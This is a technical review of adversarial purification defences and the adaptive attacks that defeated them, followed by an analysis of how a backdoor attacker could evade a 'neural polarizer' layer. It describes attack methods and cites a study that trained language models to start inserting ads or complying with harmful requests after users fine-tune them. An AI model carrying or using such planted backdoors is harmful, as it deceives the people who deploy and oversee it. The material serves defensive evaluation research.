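MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) defends a classifier with autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce normal pictures, and does not depend on obfuscated gradients. Detectors reject pictures that an autoencoder reproduces badly, and a "reformer" passes the autoencoder's output to the classifier. Against each of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 by someone unaware of the defence, MagNet caught or correctly classified more than 75% of adversarial pictures. Meng and Chen reported that an attacker who had the reformer's weights could always fool it. They proposed keeping those weights secret by training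 eight autoencoders and choosing one at random. An attack computed on one autoencoder almost always worked if MagNet used the same one, and failed more than 90% of the time if it used another. With a one-in-eight chance of a match, accuracy was about 80%.

This test assumed that the attacker would practise on only one autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 of their own and searched for pictures that fooled all of them. They also made their own detectors ten times as strict as MagNet's. The pictures fooled a separately trained MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The changes had to be larger than for an unprotected classifier, with an average L2 norm of 0.45 instead of 0.30 on CIFAR-10. The method resembles EOT, with the defender's unknown weights in place of the random transformation.

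Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a purifier that uses a generator to remove perturbations, by running a standard attack through the purifier and the classifier together. The attack found pictures that the purifier moved farther from the originals, increasing their average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

The fourth purifier, the high-level representation guided denoiser, seems closest in its reasoning to the neural polarizer. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) noticed that an ordinary denoiser removes most of a perturbation from the pixels, but the small remainder grows from layer to layer and still changes the classifier's answer. So they trained their denoiser to make the classifier's later signals match those for the clean picture, even if the pixels differed. On ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs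 in 1,000 classes, accuracy on pictures with perturbations of up to 4 brightness levels rose from 14.5% to 75.2%. A related version placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

Liao and colleagues called these attacks "white-box", but acknowledged in a footnote that they were "oblivious", because the attacker knew the classifier and ignored the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% at the same limit of 4 levels, and they could make the classifier give any label they chose. They needed neither BPDA nor EOT, because the denoiser has usable gradients and no randomness. The neural polarizer also has usable gradients, because it is linear.

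| Purifier | Test | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy when re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | CIFAR-10, attacker lacks the purifier's weights | about 80% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, up to 8 levels per value | 46%, attacker unaware | 9%, attacker has everything |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, attacker has everything | 70% to over 95%, depending on the model | 55% |
| Representation guided denoiser | ImageNet, up to 4 levels per value | 75.2%, attacker unaware | 0%, attacker has everything |

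In some rows, the two figures come from different kinds of attacker. The original tests of PixelDefend and the denoiser attacked only the classifier, so much of the drop may be due to the later attacker knowing more. The original test of Defense-GAN already used an attacker with full knowledge, so the difference there comes from how well the attack was built.

### What held up in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. The designers argued that their defences were robust against attackers with full access, but offered no proofs. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

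Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for two defences, neither of which is a purifier. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training with PGD held up best, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of about 8 levels. A variant called cascade adversarial training had only 15% accuracy at half that limit, but its designers had claimed little for it.

PixelDefend did not make an adversarially trained classifier more robust, and thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, made one less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The network had been trained against a weak attack, which did not make it robust to a stronger one.

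According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still has this standing, but it becomes expensive for large models, protects poorly against kinds of perturbation that were absent from training, and lowers clean accuracy.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Designers of new defences took notice, and Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share who tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to find out whether these tests could be trusted. Most of the papers included adaptive attacks, though three had no explicit analysis of them. Using existing techniques, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences to well below the published figures. Twelve of the design teams acknowledged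 that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

Many of the original attacks had been designed for earlier defences and were poorly suited to the new ones. Even a careful test could fall short, as it did for ME-Net, a purifier that deletes a random share of the pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its designers used BPDA and repeated the attack from many random starting points, but they did not average the gradient over the random deletions within each step. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced their results of 35% accuracy under attack for a normally trained model and 50% for an adversarially trained one. When they averaged the gradient over 40 deletions per step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without ME-Net gives the same network more than 40%, so here too the purifier had made the model less robust.

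The tests of mixup inference, a defence that blends each input with other pictures, had a related fault. The designers averaged the pictures produced by several failed attacks, when they should have averaged the gradients during one attack. Their adaptive attack left the model with about 57% accuracy. An attack through the whole blending step left it with 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

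Other attacks stopped too early. One defence trained several networks to disagree with each other, and its designers reported 48% accuracy against ten-step attacks. Accuracy fell to 26% with triple the step size, then to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps and 7% with three repetitions. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and moves towards the original, eventually reduced it to zero.

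Some attacks optimised the wrong objective. One defence used a separate detector for each class, and an attacker had to fool only the detector for the classifier's predicted label. The designers' attack used part of its limited perturbation on the other detectors. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one label at a time and reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. Another team had combined four objectives into one complicated loss, and its version of PGD omitted the step that takes the sign of the gradient.

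The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to destroy gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest signals and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can alter which signals survive and make the loss jump. The designers believed that attacks without gradients would be even weaker than those with them, and tested the defence with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy. Such copies can differ considerably inside, so these examples often fail against the original network. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over thousands of random points around the picture. Their attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

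One of the three papers without an adaptive test described another purifier, which compresses a picture into its strongest wave patterns and rebuilds it. The designers had shown only that it repaired adversarial examples made for an unprotected classifier. Every part of it had usable gradients. An attack through the whole system typically had to change 14.8 pixels of an MNIST digit, compared with 15 for a classifier with no defence.

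Some defences kept accuracy above zero under attack, and Tramèr and colleagues do not argue that the ideas behind them are worthless. ME-Net's classifier, for instance, kept about 10% accuracy even when they attacked it without the purifier, so training on damaged pictures had given it some robustness. Their main conclusion is that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they doubt that anyone can automate fitting an attack to a defence.

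### A checklist that can miss the problem

Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs that a defence may be obfuscating its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples made on a different model left 67% accuracy, while the designers' full-access attack left 80%.
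- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success, as happened with Defense-GAN.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger limit on the perturbation doesn't make the attack more successful.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but designers began to use it as a test and to conclude that their gradients were sound if none of the signs appeared.

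Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, whose designers had reported none of the five signs. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns during training how strong the noise should be. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training for both. At a limit of 4 brightness levels, PGD left 50.94% accuracy without noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, more than six points below that of the network without noise. The noisy network classified ordinary pictures better, at 82.02% against 78.12%, so it may have exchanged some robustness for clean accuracy.

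The result was similar for a second type of network, a transformer trained on all 1,000 classes. The noise appeared to add about four points but actually subtracted more than one. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist but caution that even this may miss some cases.

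## Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

Since 2022, many purifiers have used diffusion models. The measured robustness of these purifiers has dropped several times as researchers improved their attacks.

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from pictures in many small steps. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and repeats these steps until a realistic picture appears. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which starts instead from the picture to be purified, with some noise added.

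### How DiffPure works

Each picture goes through three stages:

1. DiffPure adds random noise to every pixel value, up to a level that the defender has chosen.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise over about 100 steps and adds a little fresh noise at each one.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

If x_a is the incoming picture, the first stage produces

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

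Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The time t* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise), and α shrinks from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly set t* to 0.1, where α is about 0.9 under the usual noise schedule. The added noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, while the attacker in the standard test can change each value by at most 8 levels.

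Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked pictures become statistically more alike as the noise increases. The diffusion model then fills in detail it has learned from clean pictures, which should not include the attacker's pattern. But too much noise destroys the object in the picture, so the defender has to compromise. In their tests, the best noise level ranged from 0.075 for small changes to each pixel to 0.15 for an attack that shifts pixels around.

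To compute the gradient of the whole system, an attacker has to trace it back through every denoising step, each of which runs a large network. Ordinary backpropagation needs more memory as the number of steps grows. The noise also differs on every run, so the attacker has to average over many purifications. In *DiffBreak*, a 2025 re-evaluation, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu measured about 17 seconds for one attack step on a CIFAR-10 picture, using ten purifications and a data-centre graphics card. An attack of 100 steps would take almost half an hour per picture. Purification also slows the defender's system, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use.

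Much of DiffPure's apparent strength came from its randomness. When Nie and colleagues used a version of the denoising process that adds no fresh noise, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that these purifiers mainly keep attackers from finding a good direction for a perturbation, and have little ability to remove an effective perturbation once an attacker has found it.

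### Better gradients

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 brightness levels. This was 5.44 percentage points better than the best adversarial training on the same network without extra data. They attacked the full system with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, and averaged over 20 purifications. To save memory, they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every step. The method gives the exact gradient in theory, but numerical errors make it inexact in practice.

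Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a simpler approximation that removed the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fitted into memory. PGD with these gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% for PGD with adjoint gradients. Even with the better gradients, AutoAttack reduced accuracy only to 63.60%, so it was a poor choice for this randomised defence.

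BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, was the weakest attack, leaving accuracy at 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that this is because BPDA usually uses the identity function as a stand-in for the defense. That is close to what JPEG compression and blurring do, but diffusion purifiers change the structure of even a clean picture.

Other researchers got similar results. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% for DiffPure under an attack that used full gradients and many more purifications per step. GDMP, a related purifier that steers the denoising towards the original picture, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack.

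### Repeated attempts

All of these tests purified the finished adversarial picture once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. When a defence is random, the result depends partly on luck. Suppose an attacked picture fools the system one time in five. A single test will usually count it as correctly classified, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. This matters for a login system or a spam filter, where one success may be enough.

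In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues scored each picture on ten purifications. They found that 46.3% of attacked pictures fooled DiffPure in some of the ten runs but not in others. They also questioned averaging gradients over all purifications. If a darker background would fool the classifier after half of the purifications and a lighter one after the other half, the two gradients cancel and the attack makes no progress. Their own attack estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives those more weight.

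The attack reduced accuracy to 42.54% averaged over the ten purifications, compared with 52.73% for PGD with ordinary averaging. If a picture counts as correct only when the classifier gets all ten right, accuracy under the attack was 22.66%. The two measures have different baselines because DiffPure makes mistakes even without an attacker. On clean pictures, average accuracy was 90.98%, but the classifier got all ten purifications right for only 76.56% of pictures.

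Kassis and colleagues then found errors in how earlier attacks, including Wang and colleagues', computed gradients. Some code probably rounded the time of each denoising step differently in the forward and backward passes. At DiffPure's usual settings, this made the error about as large as the gradient itself. Wang and colleagues' code ran the purifier in small steps but computed gradients as though it had taken larger ones. After correcting these errors, Kassis and colleagues reduced the share of images classified correctly all ten times to 17.19% with ordinary averaging.

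Kassis and colleagues argue that accurate gradients make Wang and colleagues' selective weighting unnecessary. When the prediction was decided by majority vote over ten purifications, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was almost the same with selective weighting (38.28%) as without it (39.45%), and on GDMP the attack did clearly worse with it. But on the stricter measure, which requires all ten predictions to be right, selective weighting reduced DiffPure's accuracy further, to 10.16%. Kassis and colleagues attribute that difference to chance, although it amounts to 18 of their 256 pictures.

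| Test of DiffPure | Network | Counted as correct if the classifier is right on | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WideResNet-28-10 | one purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | one purification | 46.84% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-70-16 | average over ten | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-70-16 | all ten | 22.66% |
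| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WideResNet-70-16 | all ten | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WideResNet-70-16 | most of ten | 39.45% |

The lowest figures may exaggerate how easily an attacker could beat a deployed system. Kassis and colleagues check ten purifications at every step of the attack and stop at the first success, so a 100-step attack gets up to 1,000 chances. The successful picture may have worked partly because of a lucky draw of noise that the deployed system will not repeat. In another test without this problem, they ran the attack for 20 steps, then purified the result 20 more times. The classifier was right all 20 times for 35.16% of pictures.

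*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) also scores attacks on fresh noise, testing software agents that read web-shop pages. An attack through the purifier lowered the agents' accuracy from 39.6% to 12.1% when the purifier only added noise, and from 40.0% to 8.3% when it used JPEG compression.

Diffusion purification can also weaken a classifier that is already robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure improved adversarially trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues tested one that had 60.0% accuracy under attack without DiffPure. With DiffPure in front of it, its average accuracy was between 51.75% and 53.65%, depending on the attack.

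### Majority voting and smoother perturbations

A defender can purify each picture several times and accept the most common label. In the one-in-five example, the chance that six or more of ten purifications fail is under 1%. Voting does not help with pictures that fool the classifier more than half the time, and the attacker can aim for those.

Kassis and colleagues measured 39.45% accuracy for DiffPure with votes from ten purified copies of each picture and 47.72% with 128, even though the attacker also averaged over 128 purifications in the second case. Purifying a picture took 6.5 seconds with ten copies and 26.5 seconds with 128. Voting improved on classifying a single purification, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

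Kassis and colleagues then defeated the vote with a different kind of faint perturbation. Most attacks change neighbouring pixels independently, and the purifier's noise tends to hide such changes. Their attack made smoother changes that neighbouring pixels share. It left DiffPure with 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 128 votes, and 0% on three ImageNet classifiers. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the attack limited how different the picture could look according to a perceptual measure, instead of letting each value change by up to 8 levels.

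Newer designs have had mixed results. MimicDiffusion generates the whole image from noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.26% accuracy under attack, but the gradients they used left out the guidance, the only way the input affects the output. When Kassis and colleagues included it, accuracy fell to 27.73% with 128 votes. *TARO* (2026) reports that the smoother attack reduces two standard diffusion purifiers to 0%, while its own purifier stays substantially more robust.

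Computing requirements still limit some tests. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) reports that its purifier withstands an attacker who knows about it. That attacker used approximate gradients because full ones would have required too much computation. The first test of DiffPure had the same weakness.

### Generative purifiers for triggers

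Several groups have used diffusion models to remove backdoor triggers from pictures. These purifiers do not need the classifier's weights, so they suit a customer who can only send pictures to a model and read its answers:

- ZIP blurs the picture and removes its colour to damage any trigger, then has a pretrained diffusion model restore the lost content.
- DataElixir looks for pictures with suspicious labels and purifies those with a diffusion model.
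- SampDetox adds weak noise everywhere and strong noise where it locates a visible trigger, then removes both.

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared the three purifiers against five attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 99.89% to 2.73% with ZIP, 1.32% with DataElixir and 0.90% with SampDetox. Robust accuracy was only 69% to 74%, because purification also damaged the pictures. The paper's own purifier blurs the picture and restores it with a text-to-image model, guided by a description that another network computes from the original picture. It reached 85.00% robust accuracy with an attack success rate of 1.19%.

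These averages depend heavily on the trigger. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) tested ZIP and SampDetox with a larger patch and got almost the opposite result. The table combines attack success rates after purification from both papers. Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes, here at 256 by 256 pixels.

| Dataset and trigger | Tested by | ZIP | DataElixir | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 by 2 patch | Yu and colleagues | 0.90% | 0.96% | 1.04% |
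| CIFAR-10, 6 by 6 patch | Miah and Bi | 100% | not tested | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, smooth low-frequency pattern | Miah and Bi | 74.8% | not tested | 40.0% |
| Imagenette, random pattern mixed in at 20% | Yu and colleagues | 4.58% | 96.66% | 97.71% |
| Imagenette, cartoon mixed in at 10% | Yu and colleagues | 15.77% | 1.30% | 1.19% |

The two groups used different networks and perhaps different settings, so patch size may not explain the whole difference. On traffic signs, for example, SampDetox's clean accuracy averaged 51.94% in Yu and colleagues' test and 87.5% in Miah and Bi's.

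Neither comparison shows much about how these purifiers would fare against an informed attacker. The five attacks in Yu and colleagues' main comparison and the ten in Miah and Bi's all predate the three purifiers, so nobody designed them to evade these defenses. ODPure is an exception among backdoor purifiers because its designers tested informed attackers. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a newer attack with success rates of 72% to 98% on three datasets before purification with DataElixir and 51% to 82% after.

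### Why some triggers survive

The formula for DiffPure's first stage shows why added noise hides a large trigger less well than a faint perturbation. If δ is the change the attacker makes to a picture, a standard measure of how easily one can still tell the noisy clean picture from the noisy altered one is

$$D = \frac{\alpha\,\|\delta\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Nie and colleagues also use in their proof. More noise makes α smaller and reduces D, but D also grows with the squared norm of the change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a squared norm of about 3. A white 6 by 6 patch on a black corner changes 108 values by 1 each, so its squared norm is 108. At the same noise level, D is about 36 times as large for the patch. A defender could add enough noise to hide the patch, but would also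 lose much of the rest of the picture.

The restoration stage can also put the trigger back. A diffusion model keeps or completes whatever looks like a plausible part of a picture, and it cannot distinguish a coloured square or a pair of glasses used as a trigger from ordinary content. Miah and Bi suggest that the models in ZIP and SampDetox redraw the 6 by 6 patch. *BadToken* (2025), which plants backdoors in a model that describes pictures in words, gives direct evidence. After ZIP had processed the pictures, the trigger patterns, especially patches, were often still recognisable, and they still activated the backdoor.

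The evidence is mixed on whether natural-looking triggers survive best. ZIP did worse against the cartoon than against the random pattern, while DataElixir and SampDetox removed the cartoon but failed almost completely on the random pattern. The cartoon was fainter, at 10% instead of 20%, and activated the backdoor less reliably to begin with, so these results do not separate the effect of its appearance from that of its strength.

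*BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every trigger the same way. Some newer purifiers look for the trigger first. The one in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) tests which regions of a picture affect the model's answer and redraws only those. This preserves more of the picture, but it gives an attacker a reason to spread the trigger out. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, BDMAE, an earlier purifier that also redraws suspicious regions, reduced the success rate of the 2 by 2 patch to 0.66%, but the success rate of a cartoon mixed into the whole picture was still 97.00%. An attacker who knew only which purifier the defender used could choose the cartoon without computing any gradients.

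### Backdoors in the diffusion model

The defender also has to trust the diffusion model. DiffPure and ZIP both use pretrained models, and a defender who downloads one takes the same risk of a backdoor as someone who downloads a classifier. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes backdoors in several kinds of diffusion model, including those that generate pictures without a prompt and those that take a picture as input. It also lists defences, such as TERD and Diff-Cleanse, which try to reconstruct the hidden trigger from the model.

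A purifier built on such a model could work normally on clean pictures and ordinary triggers, yet turn a picture containing the model's secret trigger into one that the classifier gets wrong, even if the classifier has no backdoor. Yu and colleagues explicitly assume that the network that describes the picture for their purifier is trustworthy. Defenders who use someone else's diffusion model need to make the same assumption about it, or check it for backdoors before relying on it.

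## Whether the lesson carries over from adversarial inputs to backdoors

So many purifiers for adversarial inputs have failed against informed attackers that it is tempting to expect the same of purification layers for backdoors. Written out in steps, the argument from history goes like this:

1. The purifier did well against attacks that nobody had aimed at it.
2. An informed attacker can compute what the purifier does, or imitate it closely enough to practise on.
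3. Within the limits on the attacker, enough room remains for some attack to succeed.
4. So an informed attacker will beat the purifier.

The neural polarizer clearly meets the first condition, doing well against older attacks. But almost every published defence meets it, including the few that later held up, so this is little evidence of whether the polarizer will hold up too. The argument depends on whether attackers can imitate the layer and how much freedom they have. For backdoors, both depend on the order in which the attacker and defender act.

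### The order of moves

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) applies these games to machine learning under attack, where the defender commits first and the attacker responds. Research on adversarial examples usually follows this order. Athalye and colleagues, for instance, could experiment on PixelDefend after it was finished.

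With a purification layer, the attacker moves first and may also move last:

1. The attacker trains a network, plants a backdoor and publishes the weights.
2. The defender downloads the network and trains a layer for it. The attacker has not seen the defender's clean images or the random seeds that decide, for example, the order of the batches.
3. The attacker presents a picture with a trigger. This can be the original trigger or, for an attacker with access to the defended model, a changed one that works better.

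*Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) studies a game over algorithms that find communities in networks. The attacker moves first and assumes that the defender will respond as well as possible. The same assumption gives a formal statement of the backdoor attacker's problem.

### The attacker's problem as an optimisation

An attacker who controls the training and expects a purification layer looks for

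$$\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{D,s}\left[\max_{\Delta \in S}\; \Pr_x\left[f_{w,\,\theta(w,D,s)}(x_\Delta) = T\right]\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_x\left[f_w(x) = y\right] \ge c$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- w stands for the weights that the attacker publishes, and f_w for the network without the layer.
- D is the defender's set of clean images and s the random seeds. The attacker knows neither, so the expectation E averages over the likely ones.
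- θ(w, D, s) is the layer that the defender's training produces. It depends on w because the defender finds surrogate triggers by searching through the attacker's own network.
- x_Δ is a picture x with the trigger Δ, S is the set of triggers the attacker may use, and T is the target label. The probability inside the brackets is the attack success rate on the defended model.
- y is the true label, and c is the lowest clean accuracy that a buyer would accept.

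The inner maximum over Δ is inside the expectation because the attacker can test the finished layer before choosing a trigger. Suppose the defender's seeds lead to one of two layers with equal probability, and each layer blocks a different one of two triggers. An attacker who can test the layer first always succeeds, while one who must choose the trigger in advance succeeds half the time. Choosing in advance moves the maximum outside the expectation, which can lower the result but never raise it.

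The set S needs limits, because otherwise an attacker could paste a picture of a speed-limit sign over the stop sign and succeed without using the backdoor. An attacker who can only poison data also has a harder problem than the formula describes, because someone else's training run turns the poisoned samples into weights.

To solve the problem with gradients, the attacker needs a loss L that is low when the defended model answers T. Its gradient has two parts:

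$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \left(\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

The first part is the effect of the weights while the layer stays fixed. The second is their effect on the layer that the defender will train. Computing the second part exactly requires tracing back through the defender's whole training run. With 2,500 images, 50 epochs and batches of 128, that run has about 1,000 updates, each of which includes a PGD search.

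A method that needs less computation leaves out the second part. The attacker trains a layer, holds it fixed while adjusting the weights to get past it, then trains a new layer and repeats. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried this kind of alternation on defences that update the model after receiving the attacker's pictures. It worked poorly because pictures that fooled the previous model did not reliably fool the model updated on them.

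Attacking several likely models at once worked much better. One of the defences, DENT, had appeared to add more than 20 percentage points to the robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but it added less than 3 under the new attacks. By analogy, an attacker who expects a polarizer should train the weights against many copies of the layer, made with different images and seeds.

### Imitating a layer that does not exist yet

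An attacker who holds the finished model can compute the layer's effect exactly, but one who acts before the model is finished has to imitate the layer. Some evidence suggests that this can work. *BaDExpert* (2023) describes a detector that relies on a second network, which the defender derives from the backdoored model. To test the detector, its designers trained a copy of the second network, as an attacker could, and optimised triggers against the copy. When they used the defender's training settings, the copy was about as useful to the attacker as the real network.

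Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case in *Watch your steps*, in which the attacker does not know what data the later training will use. They trained language models to behave normally until a user fine-tunes them, and then to misbehave. During this training, they repeatedly simulated 50 steps of fine-tuning on a general-purpose dataset and adjusted the weights so that the bad behaviour appeared after those steps. They treated the combined slope of the simulated steps as 1 to avoid tracing back through them, the same shortcut often used for a purifier in BPDA.

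They then fine-tuned the models for 2,000 steps on several datasets. Phi-2 inserted an advertisement into 65.3% of its answers after training on mathematics, 47.2% after programming and 43.8% after medical questions, but only 0.6% after AlpacaGPT4, a set of general instructions. A second planted behaviour, complying with harmful requests, was more reliable. A Llama model with 3 billion weights showed it in 55.5% to 94.7% of tests, depending on the dataset, compared with 11.0% to 42.7% for an ordinary version fine-tuned in the same way.

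These results show that an attacker can prepare weights for training they will never see, though not with certainty. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that the attack only has to succeed in a fair share of the later training runs. How well this would work against a polarizer can only be inferred. The polarizer should be easier to predict than fine-tuning, because only one layer changes and it always starts as the identity function. But its training also searches for signals like those of a backdoor, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do.

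The defender's randomness may help. Chen and colleagues found that adversarially retraining a model with fresh randomness, after the attacker had acted, made it significantly more robust to every attack they tried. But their defender also trained on the attacker's images, and the polarizer's defender has only clean ones. New random seeds would protect the polarizer only if they produced layers that block different signals, and layers trained the same way may be very similar.

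A defender could also vary the layer's position, but not by much, because the polarizer works well only near the end of the network.

### Who depends on gradients

Obfuscated gradients are not the polarizer's likely weakness. The finished layer computes z = a ⊙ (Wh) + b, so the gradient that passes back through it is

$$\nabla_h L = W^{\top}\left(a \odot \nabla_z L\right)$$

W and a are constants. The layer does no rounding, uses no randomness and adds only one step to the computation, so it has none of the three usual causes of obfuscated gradients.

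A simplified model has one channel for octagons, o, and one for yellow squares, q. It answers "speed limit" if 3q − o is positive and "stop" otherwise. A stop sign with the trigger has o = 2 and q = 1, so the score is 1 and the backdoor works. A polarizer that reduces the square channel to a tenth changes the score to 0.3q − o, or −1.7, and the model answers "stop". The gradient still correctly gives how much raising q or lowering o would help the attacker. If the polarizer removed q completely, the gradient for q would correctly be zero, because no change to q could affect the answer. With a rounding purifier, by contrast, the gradient can be zero even when a successful input is close by.

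Athalye and colleagues note that when a purifier is smooth and differentiable, an attacker can often defeat it using ordinary gradients through the whole system. The representation guided denoiser failed this way.

The class-conditional polarizer's choice of filter is its one step without a useful gradient. An attacker can get round this by fixing one label's filter at a time and searching for an image that makes the polarizer choose that filter and still gets past it. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so this takes at most ten searches. A test that ran PGD without handling this step could overstate the defence's robustness.

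The polarizer's defender depends on gradients more than the attacker does, because the attacker planted the trigger and can start any search from it. The defender has only clean pictures and must use PGD to find a stand-in for the trigger. If that search goes wrong, the layer learns to block the wrong signals, as probably happened when Zhu and colleagues deliberately aimed the search at the wrong label.

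An attacker who controls the weights can try to mislead this search. *Gradient Shaping*, by a different group (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), showed that this can work against trigger inversion, in which a defender uses gradients to reconstruct the trigger. Common backdoors are easy to find because they respond to many variations of their trigger, but an attacker can train a backdoor to respond to a much narrower range. The paper's tests did not include the polarizer, whose search only has to find something that produces signals similar to the trigger's.

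A failed gradient search made the older purifiers' test results look too good, but a failed search while training the polarizer would make the layer itself worse. The defender can use the fixes that attackers developed, such as more steps and several random starting points. Training is so quick that even a search ten times as long would be practical, although an attacker who expected this could prepare for it too.

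### How much room the attacker has

Accurate gradients do not guarantee that a successful attack exists. In the two-channel example, an attacker who could change only q would have to raise it above 6.7, and there may be no permitted trigger that can do that.

Attackers who can change the trigger after seeing the finished model probably have the most freedom to adapt. Ordinary networks have adversarial examples close to most images, and a single linear layer trained on 2,500 images is unlikely to remove them all. But an attack that uses these examples might succeed even on a network without a backdoor, so its success alone would not show that the purifier had failed to block the backdoor.

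An attacker who relies on the planted trigger needs a backdoor whose signals the layer cannot separate from normal ones. Standard attacks produce signals that are easy to separate. Zhu and colleagues computed the main direction of the feature maps for clean pictures and for triggered ones. After the layer, triggered pictures had a strong component along the clean direction and a weak one along the triggered direction. If a triggered picture instead produced the same signals as a real picture of the target class, any filter that stopped it would stop the real one too. An attacker with millions of weights to adjust may be able to get close to this. Adap-Blend, which tries to keep poisoned samples from forming a separate cluster, did not evade the polarizer, but it only poisons the data and does not train against the layer.

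The need to keep clean accuracy high also limits the attacker. *Plato's Form* (2026) tests this on a purifier that edits a language model's weights instead of adding a layer. The defender simulates many backdoors, averages the weight changes they cause into a "prototype", and removes whatever resembles it from a suspect model. The attacker knew this and amplified the backdoor's part of the weights in advance. Amplifying it by a factor of 1.5 reduced clean accuracy to 48.3% on a task where an honestly trained model scored 91.0%, and a factor of 2 made the model's output incoherent. At a factor of 1.2 the model remained usable, but purification cut the attack success rate to 8.6% on that task and 11.1% on another. The success rate stayed below 10% even when the attacker had the defender's exact prototype.

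The test is encouraging, but the attacker only made the backdoor stronger in a direction that the purifier was already removing. If a purifier removes 95% of a signal, amplifying the signal by a factor of 1.2 leaves 6% of the original strength instead of 5%. A better attacker would look for weights that produce the same behaviour without resembling the prototype.

Evading a defence can also make the attack worse. In the *BaDExpert* tests, triggers that avoided detection better had to be larger and succeeded less often.

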